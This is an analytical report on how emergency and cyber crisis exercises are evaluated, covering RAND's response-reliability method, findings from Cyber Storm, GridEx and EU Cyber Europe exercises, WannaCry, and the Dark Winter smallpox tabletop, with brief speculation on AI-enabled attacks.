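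Publishing the reasoning behind a rating would also help. *How Can We Make Disaster Management Evaluations More Useful?* (Beerens, Tehler and Pelzer), which reports an experiment with 84 Dutch mayors and crisis management professionals, divides a written evaluation into a description of what the evaluators examined, their analysis and their conclusions. A rating on its own contains only the conclusion. If the report also includes the fact that, for example, four hospitals received the alert 70 minutes after the attack, a reader who disagrees with the evaluator's standard can apply another one.

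### Response reliability

Even if evaluators agreed perfectly, a minister would still not know how likely the response is to fail next time. RAND, an American research organisation, has developed a method intended to estimate this, which Jackson proposed in 2008 under the name "response reliability". *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010) defines response reliability as the probability that a response system will deliver at least a given level of capability in a future emergency.

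The method comes from engineering, where analysts use it to find out how aircraft and power stations might break down. It has four steps:

1. Map the response, including which tasks depend on which others.
2. List the failure modes, meaning the ways in which each part could go wrong.
3. Estimate how likely each failure is.
4. Estimate what each failure would do to the response and how severe the effect would be.

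Jackson's simplest example is an evacuation that depends on one bus. If the bus has a 20 per cent chance of breaking down and there is no backup, the plan is at most 80 per cent reliable, and probably less, because the driver might not turn up or a flood might block the road. If the plan has four buses and needs all of them, losing one cuts capacity by a quarter but doesn't stop the evacuation. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how much time is left before the hurricane arrives.

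For a plan in which every step has to work and the steps fail independently, the reliability R is the product of the probabilities that each step works:

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a response depends on ten independent steps all succeeding, and each is 95 per cent reliable, the whole response is only about 60 per cent reliable (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). It fails about two times in five, although each step looks dependable. To make the whole response 95 per cent reliable, the organisation would have to raise the reliability of each step to about 99.5 per cent.

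An after-action report could easily miss that this ten-step response fails 40 per cent of the time. In a single exercise, at least nine of the steps will succeed about 91 per cent of the time. The report would then contain at most one bad rating, which most readers would consider a strong result. But every step is necessary, so one bad rating means that the response failed. Even ten good ratings would not rule out a 40 per cent failure rate, because the response would still earn them in the other 60 per cent of exercises.

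Most real responses can also fail partly, so Jackson and colleagues worked through a more complex example. In it, an organisation has 300 responders who deliver a medical treatment from one central location. Each can treat about five people in the time available, so the organisation can in theory treat up to about 1,500 patients. They listed ten failure modes and gave each an illustrative probability and severity.

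Two of the ten failures, missing supplies and a disturbance by the public at the staging area, would stop the response entirely, but the researchers rated both as unlikely. Calls from people who did not need help would only slow the response, but they were both likely and serious. The absence of a senior leader was moderately likely and affected five different functions, from receiving the first notification to assigning responders. A planner who considered only the most dramatic failures would probably have overlooked the unnecessary calls and the absent leader.

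The researchers then simulated 1,000 responses at a time to see how different kinds of failure affect small and large emergencies. A 10 per cent chance that the response never starts lowers reliability by 10 percentage points, whatever the number of patients. If the response can stop at any moment, reliability falls by about 10 points for an emergency near the maximum but only about 5 points for an emergency half that size, because the responders may have treated everyone before the failure occurs. A failure at the start that reduces capacity by a tenth makes almost no difference unless the emergency is close to the maximum.

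A single reliability figure is not enough, because a ministry might be 95 per cent reliable when 11 of 40 hospitals lose their records and 30 per cent reliable when all 40 do. HSEEP evaluators would see only how it performed in the scenario the planners had chosen.

### When failures are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the steps fail independently. In an attack on hospitals, the contact list, email system and telephones may all run on the same network, so one intrusion can disable all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

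When steps share a cause of failure, multiplying their reliabilities can underestimate the reliability of the whole response. For ten steps that are each 95 per cent reliable, the product is about 60 per cent. If all ten depend on the same network and fail only when it does, the response is 95 per cent reliable. If no two steps ever fail in the same response, each spoils a different 5 per cent of responses, and reliability drops to 50 per cent. Without knowing how the steps are connected, an analyst can say only that the response's reliability is between 50 and 95 per cent.

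Unlike extra necessary steps, backups make overall failure less likely. If one bus fails 20 per cent of the time, two independent buses both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. If both are kept in a garage that floods, the second bus may add almost no protection. Organisations that rely on backups should therefore worry more about common causes of failure than organisations with long chains of necessary steps.

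An attack also makes the estimates less accurate, because the 95 per cent for each step may come from ordinary days. An AI system that attacks a ministry could look for the step whose failure would do the most harm, or disable the main system and its backup together. A step could then be far less likely to work than its record suggests. Mapping the response is still worthwhile, because it shows the ministry which steps share a network or a supplier without requiring any probability estimates.

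People can also work around failures in a plan. If the email fails, the duty officer may send the alert from her own phone, so a step that looks necessary on the map may not be. But working around a failure can delay other tasks. Jackson and colleagues treat each failure mode separately to keep the method practical, and acknowledge that this ignores how many small failures could add up until the whole response collapses.

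### Looking for failures in after-action reports

The RAND researchers wanted to know whether organisations already collect the information the method needs. They built a detailed model of the response to a chlorine gas release, from setting up an emergency operations centre to treating the victims, and drew up a tree of possible failures for each part. They then searched 70 after-action reports on 65 responses for those failures and any description of their consequences. All but two of the reports described real incidents, so the study is better evidence about what a report can contain than about exercises in particular.

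The researchers could identify and count failures in the reports, and they looked more closely at the consequences in one case, a chlorine release at Graniteville, South Carolina. But they could not produce the kind of reliability curve they had drawn for the invented treatment programme. RAND attributes this partly to information missing from the reports, especially estimates of how serious each problem was.

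Counting failures in reports is also a poor way to estimate probabilities. The researchers used a convenience sample, meaning the reports they could readily get, and organisations may be more likely to write up unusually large or troubled responses. If a report does not mention the telephones, they may have worked, or the author may not have thought a failure worth mentioning. If 20 of 70 reports mention a communications failure, the true rate among all responses could be well above or below 29 per cent.

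An organisation can still use the counts to decide what to practise. Practitioners who discussed the work with the researchers suggested that a jurisdiction could track its own failures and add training or exercises for the parts of its response where they accumulate. This only requires describing failures the same way each time.

Where data are missing, experts have to supply the estimates, so response reliability then shares some of the weaknesses of the HSEEP ratings. Two experts may disagree about the chance that a duty officer misses a call, just as two evaluators may disagree about how well he handled it. Jackson thought that assessments might be able to distinguish only broad levels, such as "high" from "medium", and would probably not detect an improvement of a few percentage points.

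Reliable estimates are even harder to make for AI-enabled crises, because there are few past cases to count and few experts who have handled one. A ministry could reasonably estimate how often its duty officer answers the telephone by testing it every week, but it would have much less evidence for estimating how likely an AI developer is to shut down a misbehaving agent within an hour. The ministry should report the two estimates separately, because multiplying them would hide how much of the result is a guess.

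## What Cyber Storm and GridEx reports keep finding

Cyber Storm and GridEx are American exercise series that take place every two years. Their organisers publish after-action reports, so readers can see whether a weakness from one edition comes up again in a later one. A repeated finding may mean that nobody fixed the weakness, but it may also mean that the scenarios got harder, new organisations joined, or the evaluators were looking for it.

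### Who plays and what is simulated

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors the Cyber Storm exercises. The first, in 2006, had 500 participants, according to HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*. The ninth, in April 2024, had more than 2,200, according to CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). They came from over 100 companies, 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states and 11 partner countries, and ranged from customer-care staff to senior leaders.

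Cyber Storm is a functional exercise, and nobody attacks a real network. Players stay at their usual workplaces. Organisers in a control cell near Washington send each player updates, called injects, on how the attack has affected their organisation, and the player responds according to its policies (CISA, 2022). In 2024, employees of cloud companies also sat in a simulation cell, ready to help customers who contacted them. Players also had to deal with simulated news and social media. In the scenario, a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes exploited badly configured cloud services and mainly disrupted the food industry.

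The cloud companies' employees received considerably fewer questions than the organisers had expected. CISA took this as a sign that victims are slow to contact their cloud provider, but it also offered other explanations. Some players had not yet discovered the cloud attack when the exercise ended, and others may have had the skills to cope alone. Many organisations buy cloud services through a reseller, which they would normally contact first. The low number of questions could therefore reflect either poor or good preparation.

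GridEx rehearses a combined cyber and physical attack on the North American electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards, runs it through its information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC. According to the American Public Power Association, players adapt a core scenario to their own operations. They respond for two days, and then executives and officials discuss the wider policy problems in a tabletop exercise. Adapting the scenario makes the exercise more relevant to each utility, but it also lets a utility make its own test easier.

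### Four findings across the editions

The table shows where four common findings appear. The GridEx rows draw on NERC's announcements and press coverage, which give only selected recommendations, so a dash does not mean that players had no trouble in that area.

| Exercise | Information sharing | Unclear roles | Public communication | Contact between government and companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
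| GridEx IV, 2017 | Yes | – | – | – |
| GridEx V, 2019 | – | – | – | Yes |
| GridEx VI, 2021 | Yes, with gas suppliers | – | – | – |
| GridEx VII, 2023 | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Cyber Storm IX, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Only in passing | Yes |
| GridEx VIII, 2025 | Yes | Partly, on drones | – | Yes |

Information sharing comes up most often, but the label covers quite different problems. After GridEx IV, Daily Energy Insider reported general recommendations on information sharing. After GridEx VI, NERC's *Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event* called for electricity and gas companies to coordinate better, both routinely and in emergencies. The GridEx VII recommendations included ways to keep voice and data links working, according to Daily Energy Insider. ThreatBeat reports that after the latest GridEx, NERC wanted better communication between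 the reliability coordinators, who oversee large parts of the grid, and the council of utility executives that deals with the government.

Secrecy was the main obstacle in Cyber Storm IX. Some state and company employees with security clearances complained that federal agencies still would not share sensitive information with them. Industry information-sharing centres sometimes passed a member's information to the government, which then asked them not to give it to their other members. Participants, including people from intelligence agencies, agreed that officials spent too long deciding how sensitive the information was, when much of it was already public or came from companies. Partner countries told each other roughly what was happening but held back technical details.

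The label "information sharing" can cover problems that need different solutions, such as a broken telephone line, an official who isn't allowed to share a document, or a gas company that nobody thought to call. If NERC replaced every telephone line, the label could still appear in its next report. A recurring label is therefore weak evidence that the same problem has recurred.

Unclear roles are easiest to see in Cyber Storm IX. Many organisations did not know whom to contact, while teams that had settled their roles in advance had an easier time. CISA and its partner agencies rated the attack's severity "High", but an interagency group convened by the National Security Council thought its size made it "Severe". Participants were also unsure what the government would do after it set up a special coordination group for the incident, partly because the exercise ran out of time before they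 could see the group fully at work.

Public communication is not a recurring finding on this evidence. Players in Cyber Storm IX had trouble deciding when to involve their press officers and asked for media training, but none of the report's eight findings is mainly about public communication.

A more specific complaint concerns contact between government and companies. In Cyber Storm IX, a victim might have to send much the same report to several federal agencies, and players who reported an incident heard nothing back. They preferred to deal with officials they already knew, often in regional offices. GridEx participants had related problems. In *GridEx V Report Recommends Emergency Response Plan Reviews, Enhanced Cross-Sector Coordination*, NERC asked utilities to revise their emergency plans to cover work with every level of government. Six years later, according to Unmanned Airspace,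 NERC asked for clearer guidance on drones and on the help the government would give during an attack.

Many of these findings come from participants' opinions, so some caution is needed. A company that asks for a single reporting portal, for example, would save itself work if it got one. CISA also writes that organisations consider it the logical agency to lead such a system. That may well be right, but CISA sponsored the exercise, published the report and would gain influence from the change.

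### Why a finding comes back

The scenarios have changed. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* web page describes attacks on unconventional devices in 2018, weaknesses in the core infrastructure of the internet in 2020, industrial control systems alongside office networks in 2022, and the cloud in 2024. It is difficult to say whether the scenarios also became harder, since they have no common scale of difficulty. A more complicated attack can explain why players took longer to understand what was happening, but it is a poor explanation for not knowing which official to call, because finding the right contact is about as hard in a cloud attack as in any other.

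Drones are an exception. In GridEx VIII, utilities faced the question of which technology they may legally use against drones, which earlier plans may not have considered. A new problem like this can make "unclear roles" reappear in a report even if the organisers' earlier advice on roles worked.

New participants are a stronger explanation, at least for GridEx. About 6,500 people from 450 organisations took part in 2017, or about 14 per organisation. NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* puts 2023 participation at more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations, or about 60 per organisation. Unless NERC changed how it counts, the typical participant in 2023 belonged to a much larger team. The number of organisations rose to more than 370 in 2025 (American Public Power Association, 2025).

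Such a rise in participation can hide improvement. If all 250 organisations from 2023 came back, about 120 of the 370 in 2025 were new. Suppose that 150 of the 250 had trouble finding the right official in 2023, but only 100 of them did in 2025. If newcomers struggled as often as the original group did in 2023, another 72 would have trouble. The total would rise from 150 to 172, although the returning organisations had cut their failures by a third. The finding that "many organisations did not know whom to contact" could appear in both years' reports without showing this improvement.

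Cyber Storm's participants change by design, because each edition concentrates on a different industry. The 2024 edition included 30 food and agriculture companies, some of them new to the series, according to CISA. Even organisations that return may send different people, and CISA lists inexperienced new staff among the weaknesses that players discovered.

Newcomers' inexperience is a much weaker explanation for failures on the government's side, because CISA takes part every time. It does not explain why companies file a report and hear nothing back. The exercise itself might explain that, since CISA says limited resources reduced reporting to the FBI during play. But the US Government Accountability Office found a related problem in ordinary work. In its 2023 review, which CISA cites, 13 of 21 federal and other organisations said limited sharing of classified or sensitive information was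 a challenge.

Evaluators probably also find what they are instructed to look for. CISA (2020) and CISA (2022) describe the purpose of two successive editions in almost the same words, and both mention information sharing. Two of the four objectives for 2024 were to clarify roles and to assess information sharing. Both objectives led to prominent findings, some of which were likely however well the players did, since information can nearly always be shared faster. Players also practised public communication, which was not an objective and got no finding of its own. They may have done it well, or fewer evaluators may have been watching.

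### Whether anything was fixed

The best-documented change is to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which sets out who does what in a major cyberattack. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm*, the 2010 exercise was the main one for the newly developed plan, and its organisers intended to use its lessons on roles and authorities to refine the plan. The government published the plan in 2016. In 2024, participants in Cyber Storm IX still did not understand the federal arrangements well, and CISA's report recommended that the leading agencies review their roles. CISA released a draft revision of the plan that December. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, which Matthews wrote after the public consultation closed in February 2025, still described the revision as a draft.

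The National Cybersecurity Strategy ordered the revision in 2023, so the 2024 exercise did not start the work, though it may have influenced the draft's wording. CISA was about to publish the draft for comment when the after-action report came out in September 2024. The report praises another improvement, the wider access to security logs that some cloud customers had gained, but CISA had announced that in February 2024, two months before the exercise.

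The government wrote and published a plan between the two exercises, so "nothing was fixed" is too simple. But apparently not enough people understood the plan, and a revised version will not necessarily change that. To find out, someone would have to check whether, for example, a food company's security manager now knows what happens after she reports an attack.

Evidence of change after GridEx is thinner. Manny Cancel, then head of the E-ISAC, told reporters after GridEx VII that several participants had begun to carry out some recommendations. He was well placed to know, but he had an interest in showing that the exercise worked. An example in RTO Insider's *GridEx* coverage is easier to check. New England's grid operator planned to look for ways to improve its 21-day forecast of energy shortages, and an outsider could later compare the old and new forecasting methods. The plan alone,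 however, does not show that the operator made any improvements.

GridEx's organisers introduced new ways to take part after the number of participating organisations fell in two successive editions. The number rose in 2025, which SecurityWeek attributes partly to this change. More utilities now get practice, but the change also makes the 2025 findings harder to compare with earlier ones.

The problems on the government's side have most likely persisted, since the GAO found one of them outside exercises. Repeated findings that companies are unsure whom to call are much weaker evidence of a lasting problem, because newcomers could produce them even if every returning company had improved. The organisers could distinguish between these explanations fairly easily by reporting results for new and returning organisations separately, and by repeating and timing one identical task in every edition,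 such as reaching the right federal official. They could also publish what happened to each earlier recommendation. CISA's consolidated list for 2024 pairs findings with recommendations but sets no deadlines, so readers of the next report will struggle to tell which recommendations are overdue.

### AI in the latest editions

CISA's report on Cyber Storm IX mentions no AI-enabled attack in its scenario or its eight findings. The scenario's attackers, the NS9 Snakes, used a fictional rootkit (software that gives an intruder hidden control of a system), phishing emails, infected websites and well-known hacking tools. An AI system could have written the emails or looked for badly configured accounts, but nothing in the report suggests that the organisers simulated this. CISA has rehearsed AI incidents in separate tabletop exercises.

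Public accounts of GridEx VIII also do not mention AI. Utility Dive describes a coordinated attack by a hostile state, and RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) adds a sporting event, drones and military threats. An individual utility may have added AI to its own version of the scenario, but that would be little evidence about the industry as a whole.

The findings still matter for AI-enabled crises, because victims of an automated attack would have to make many of the same decisions. They might have much less time, though, and a three-day exercise about a human attacker does not show how quickly agencies could agree on what they may share. In the cloud scenario, many customers were surprised to learn how little their provider could see of their data during an incident. A hospital that runs a commercial AI agent on its own network might similarly overestimate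 what the agent's developer can see.

CISA scheduled Cyber Storm X for autumn 2026. The announcement in HSToday lists "AI risks" among the threats facing the country but does not say whether the exercise scenario includes any. The report on the 2024 exercise took about five months to appear, so a public report on Cyber Storm X is unlikely before early 2027.

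## What multinational cyber exercises show about cross-border coordination

Players in Cyber Storm found it hard to share information among the agencies of one government. Coordinating the response to a cross-border attack is harder still, because nobody has authority over all the officials involved. The European Union has set out how news of a large cyberattack should travel between countries, and it rehearses parts of this process in several exercise series. The best-documented failure comes at the first step, when national authorities have to notice that another country is affected too.

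### From a national response team to the Council

Suppose malware shuts down a gas storage company, and the company reports this to its country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Under the Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), or Cyber Blueprint, the team should share technical details with its counterparts in the other member states through the CSIRTs network.

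If the incident could become large, the network should inform EU-CyCLONe, whose members are the national authorities that manage cyber crises. They assess the consequences, propose ways to limit the harm and brief the Council, where the member governments meet. The government holding the Council's rotating presidency can then activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response, which has an information-sharing mode and a full mode. In full mode, the presidency calls round tables to coordinate the political response.

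An incident counts as large-scale if it is too much for one country to handle or has a significant impact on at least two. Even a fairly modest attack can therefore qualify, but only if somebody knows that it affected both countries. The CSIRTs network advises EU-CyCLONe on whether an incident may qualify, and each network decides separately whether to activate. This lets engineers exchange malware samples without involving the crisis managers, but the two groups may also judge the same incident differently.

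Most of this route is less than ten years old. In 2016, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, ran a Cyber Europe exercise and found no EU framework for cooperation in a cyber crisis, no officially endorsed procedures and no central hub. Earlier exercises had already exposed the same gap, according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2016*. The European Commission published a first Blueprint in 2017, and member states launched CyCLONe in 2020 (EU Reporter, *EU countries test their ability to co-operate*, 2020). The exercises may have contributed to these changes, but the Commission was already planning its Blueprint when ENISA wrote up the 2016 results.

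The 2025 Blueprint replaces the 2017 one and keeps its division into technical, operational and political levels. CyCLONe, which did not exist in 2017, now links the technical experts to the politicians. The governments also set deadlines for several missing pieces:

| Missing piece | Who should supply it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First yearly programme of cyber exercises | Commission | June 2026 |
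| Diagrams of who informs whom and who decides | EU-CyCLONe | June 2026 |
| Proposal for compatible secure communication tools | Commission | End of 2026 |
| Common scale of incident severity | EU-CyCLONe | June 2027 |
| Agreement on the secure tools | Council, Commission, High Representative for foreign affairs and both networks | End of 2027 |

The Blueprint is a recommendation, so these deadlines are not legally binding. The Commission has since proposed a larger role for ENISA, which already provides the secretariat for both networks. EuRepoC (2026), a research project that records cyber incidents, reports that under a January 2026 draft, ENISA would actively participate in the networks.

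### The exercises and their players

Cyber Europe takes place every two years, and each edition focuses on one or two industries. The 2018 edition, on aviation, had around 900 participants from 30 countries, according to ENISA. In the 2024 edition, on energy, players spent two days in June responding online to simulated attacks on electricity and gas companies, while an organising team ran the exercise from Athens. Simulated journalists and government spokespersons added pressure.

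Sources disagree on how many people take part in Cyber Europe. ENISA's *Cyber Europe tests the EU Cyber Preparedness in the Energy Sector* (2024) reports over 1,000 experts, but the agency's after-action report estimates about 5,000 participants. The counts for 2026 differ similarly, with more than 5,000 according to ENISA and around 1,000 in the Swiss NCSC's *"Cyber Europe 2026" exercise* (2026). By the larger figures, the series has grown more than fivefold since 2018, but by the smaller ones it has hardly grown. Perhaps the larger figures include everyone who joined in at a company, while the smaller ones cover a core of specialists.

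BlueOLEx is a yearly exercise for the senior officials in CyCLONe. The 2024 edition, in Rome, continued the scenario of that year's Cyber Europe exercise and included discussions of information sharing and the criteria for escalating an incident, according to ENISA's *BlueOLEx 2024 exercise* (2024). Less senior staff have their own exercises, such as one in 2019 where more than 50 incident handlers practised the CSIRTs network's procedures, as described in ENISA's *Testing cooperation of EU CSIRTs Network during large-scale cyber-attacks* (2019).

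The G7 countries rehearse their response to cyberattacks on the financial system. Their first cross-border exercise was in June 2019. Insurance Journal's *G7 Countries Will Simulate Major Cross-Border Cyber Attack on Financial Sector* (2019), published beforehand, described a plan for 24 authorities to spend three days responding to malware in a component that many financial firms use. BloombergQuint's *G-7 Runs Cyber-Security Exercise as Financial Threats Climb* reports that finance ministers and central bank chiefs joined another exercise. The exercise on 17 April 2024 involved 23 authorities and some private companies. Its main aim, according to the US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Conducts Cross-Border Coordination Exercise in the Financial Sector* (2024), was for them to communicate and coordinate their responses effectively.

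NATO rehearses coordination among its members' cyber defenders in the Cyber Coalition exercise, where researchers also tested an AI agent in 2022. EU and NATO officials still have to connect their two systems. The Blueprint recommends a joint staff exercise and points of contact between them for a cyber crisis, so the governments evidently considered the existing links insufficient.

ENISA's after-action reports supply most of the detailed findings. The announcements about BlueOLEx and the G7 exercises mainly describe aims and participants, so they show that officials practise together but not how well. Outside research is also scarce. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first study of the subject at EU level, since earlier work dealt with individual countries.

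### Where coordination broke down

The 2024 scenario included an incident at a gas storage site that affected two member states. Companies reported their incidents well to their own national authorities. European rules required those authorities to consider whether other countries were affected, but ENISA found no clear evidence that they had. Some CSIRTs named other affected countries, but the observers could not tell how they had worked this out.

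This failure matters more than a later delay, because EU-CyCLONe can't manage an incident that nobody has recognised as shared. If an attacker disables one company in each of ten countries, each national team sees a single, perhaps manageable, incident, and the pattern only becomes visible when somebody compares the incidents.

The evidence is limited because ENISA based these findings on the impressions of observers and feedback collectors, who could have missed a telephone call between two national teams. Other exercises are weaker tests of whether authorities can recognise a shared problem. According to Finadium's *G7 conducts cross-border financial sector cyber attack scenario*, the 2024 G7 exercise assumed a large attack in all the G7 jurisdictions from the outset. This gave the authorities more time to practise coordinating but left little doubt that the problem was shared.

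Once countries know an incident affects them all, they have to agree on how serious it is. In the 2024 exercise, cybersecurity authorities struggled to assess the simulated incident's effects on energy. A CSIRT may see that a storage company's control system is down without knowing whether a neighbouring country will run short of gas. ENISA also found that authorities and energy companies within each country did not coordinate well enough to handle an incident spanning several states.

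A common severity scale would help, but it would not settle every disagreement about how severe an incident is. American officials disagreed about severity in Cyber Storm IX even within a single national system. The European scale must account for disrupted services, the number and importance of the victims, knock-on effects, and financial, reputational and political damage. Two governments could agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much political damage should count.

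Information sharing was also patchy. ENISA saw no evidence that energy companies exchanged information with their counterparts at regional or EU level, and some teams were much more willing to share than others. Some players may have been too busy with their own injects. Companies might be even more reluctant to share in a real attack, because the secrets in an exercise are invented and players have less to lose by sharing them. But a real gas shortage would also give companies a stronger reason to call each other.

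The players' own ratings were more favourable. Of the players, 92 per cent felt that the exercise had significantly improved their cybersecurity readiness. They rated themselves highly on communicating data breaches and coordinating responses, but rated their participation in EU-level networks as only moderate. These results are compatible with the observers' findings, since an engineer at a power company can get better at her job without anyone contacting a neighbouring country. ENISA had also wanted to assess how fast the CSIRTs network and CyCLONe communicate, but its report gives no times.

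Failures to reach the right person are harder to separate from problems with the exercise itself. The Register's *So. A cross-Europe cyberwar simulation. Of ransomware* (2017) reports that some participants in 2016 had no established procedures for contacting others, which made it harder to build a picture of the situation across the EU. In 2024, unclear roles were one of the two main challenges for players. ENISA's remedy was better training before the exercise and clearer definitions of roles, so some players may have been unsure of their role in the exercise rather than their duties in a real crisis.

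CyCLONe should now keep an up-to-date list of national authorities and the contact details of its officers and executives. ENISA could test the list cheaply by calling everyone on it one night without warning, and then publish how many answered.

The last step is to agree on a joint response and on what to tell the public. The 2024 exercise showed that the plans had no procedure for activating measures in a cross-border gas incident, although electricity had one under separate European rules. A gas official who did nothing may therefore have understood the situation but had no agreed next step.

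Public messages remain a national responsibility, and the Blueprint only recommends that governments coordinate them as far as possible. During an attack on a shared gas supply, one government could ask people to save gas while its neighbour told its own people there was plenty. ENISA's findings from 2024 do not show whether players avoided such contradictions.

Follow-up in 2024 was weakest on the most important findings. ENISA listed eight lessons with an owner and a deadline, but all eight concern how to run the next exercise, for example with a dashboard for tracking injects. None of them covers writing the missing gas procedure or making CSIRTs ask about other countries. ENISA explains that it can usually only suggest improvements to governments and companies. Under the 2025 Blueprint, ENISA is also asked to propose how to carry out the lessons, but it still can't compel anyone to do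 so.

### The 2026 test of the Blueprint

Cyber Europe 2026, held on 10 and 11 June, was the first EU-wide test of the new Blueprint, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). In the scenario, attackers disrupted ports and stopped cross-border trains while ransomware disabled ticketing. They also exposed passengers' data, which hacktivists used to spread disinformation. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, led CyCLONe during the exercise, according to its Digital Security Authority (2026).

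Players also practised calling on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private incident-response companies. Under the Blueprint, help from the reserve should arrive within 24 hours of a request. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) announces a forthcoming after-action report but contains no findings.

The exercise came too early to test the whole Blueprint, whatever the report finds. The common severity scale was not due for another year, and the secure communication tools were due even later. Even the diagrams of who informs whom were not due until nine days after the exercise ended. If players disagreed about severity in June 2026, that would confirm the need for a scale but would not show whether the scale works. ENISA could find out by replaying the relevant part of the scenario once the scale exists, as it has offered to do for national and industry-level fixes.

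### WannaCry as a real comparison

The WannaCry ransomware attack began spreading on 12 May 2017. ENISA's *WannaCry Ransomware* (2017), written during the response, gives an estimate of 190,000 affected computers in more than 150 countries. In Europe, the attack hit critical services such as health, energy and transport, and stopped production at several car factories. ENISA set up a task force and called the response the first case of cyber cooperation at EU level. A Commission note, the Council of the EU's *Cybersecurity* (2017), confirms that WannaCry was the first incident about which member states exchanged information through the CSIRTs network.

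The response teams followed procedures that ENISA and the member states had developed together, although the 2016 exercise had found no officially endorsed ones. The procedures may have existed then without endorsement, or been endorsed later. In either case, the lack of endorsement in 2016 did not stop the teams from cooperating. Such a finding can make a real response seem likely to go worse than it will, since people can sometimes work from draft procedures.

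However, WannaCry is weak evidence that the cooperation worked. The Commission's note attributes the limited impact to one researcher's actions. If he had done nothing, the outcome might have been much worse despite the same cooperation. The Commission concluded that response teams, police and private companies needed to work together, which is similar to what many exercises have found.

The attack also did not test the step that went worst in 2024, because computers were failing all over the world and no CSIRT had to work out whether its neighbours were affected. This probably also made it easier to agree on severity. CyCLONe did not exist yet, so the attack tested the technical level of today's route much more than the links above it.

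The NotPetya attack began on 27 June, less than two months after WannaCry. ENISA's *EU operational cooperation under test for the second time* (2017) describes the exchange between CSIRTs as secure and prompt, and credits it with a faster response within countries. The network's chair, Estonia's response team, also briefed a Council working party on cyber issues, so the information reached the political level. This suggests the teams could repeat what they had done in May. But ENISA was assessing a response it had supported, and it gave no times that an outsider could compare with those for WannaCry.

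ENISA publicised the lessons of *Cyber Europe 2016* only after WannaCry, an emergency they might have helped with. Its statement on the exercise already refers to the attack as recent. Participants would have known some of the lessons earlier from their own experience.

### What an AI-driven attack could make worse

ENISA's descriptions of the 2024 and 2026 scenarios mention no AI-driven attacker, and WannaCry spread between computers without AI or any action by users. These cases are therefore evidence about speed and scale rather than AI itself. Germany, the Netherlands and France have held tabletop exercises that deal with AI directly.

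Faster attacks would probably cause the most trouble at the handovers between levels. As a report travels from a company to the Council, several groups of people have to read it, form a judgement and pass it on. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, said of the 2026 exercise that "cyber threats cross borders in seconds" and that Europe must be able to act just as fast. Even the Cybersecurity Reserve, with its promised 24-hour response, would mostly help with recovery if an attack did its damage in minutes.

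AI could make it easier or harder to recognize that incidents in different countries share a cause. A fast attack that looks the same everywhere would be easy to recognize, as WannaCry was. But CSIRTs look for the cause of an incident partly by comparing technical traces, and an AI system that used a different method in each country would leave fewer traces in common. No published result from these exercises shows how CSIRTs would cope with that.

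A large-scale attack could also disable the channels officials use to coordinate. The Blueprint recommends backups in case the internet or telephone networks fail. Finding the right official should depend much less on whether the attacker uses AI, provided the contact list is current and available offline.

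## Bioterrorism and pandemic tabletops, from Dark Winter to AI-assisted attackers

The organisers of a tabletop about a biological attack supply almost everything in it, including the number of deaths, whereas players in Cyber Europe can follow real procedures and call real colleagues. Learning about readiness from such a tabletop therefore requires separating what the players did from what the organisers wrote.

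### Dark Winter's three meetings

The Dark Winter exercise took place at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. Four American organisations ran it, including a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, and 60 observers watched, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. A dozen current and former officials played the National Security Council and its guests. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, and William Sessions, a former FBI director, played their old roles, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

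The council met three times, on fictional dates in December 2002. It had planned to discuss Iraqi troops near Kuwait at the first meeting, on 9 December, but the players learned instead that doctors had confirmed smallpox in Oklahoma City. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so someone had presumably released it. In the organisers' script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), officials know of 20 confirmed and 30 suspected cases in three states, and have 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country.

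The players had three options for using the vaccine, all of which reserved some for the armed forces. Vaccinating only patients' contacts and key workers would leave 8.9 million doses. Vaccinating everyone in the three affected cities would leave 6.1 million, and also sending a share to every state would leave 1.4 million. The players chose to start with contacts and key workers and to inform the public fully, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), which summarises an article by the exercise's designers and their colleagues.

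By the second meeting, on 15 December, 2,000 people had smallpox, 300 had died and only 1.25 million doses of vaccine remained. The players had picked the option that used the least vaccine, but the organisers told them that political pressure had since led to much wider vaccination. Each of the three states under attack had received 1 million doses, and 12 other states had received 500,000 each. The organisers had therefore given away 9 million doses, three-quarters of the supply, between meetings. They may well have been right that governors would demand the vaccine, but the exercise isn't evidence of this because the organisers wrote that demand into the scenario.

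The players ordered emergency vaccine production and accepted an offer of doses from Russia, and the president appealed to the public to work together. In the organisers' scenario, crowds rioted at a vaccination site, hospital staff stayed at home and a fictional governor of Texas closed the border with Oklahoma.

By the third meeting, on 22 December, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, 200 of them from the vaccine. No vaccine was left. Health officials told the players that they expected to contain the epidemic. But they also gave a worst-case projection, which they called "highly speculative", of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February if there were no new vaccine and no broad containment measures. Before the exercise ended, anonymous letters to newspapers threatened further attacks unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf.

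### How the transmission rate produced three million cases

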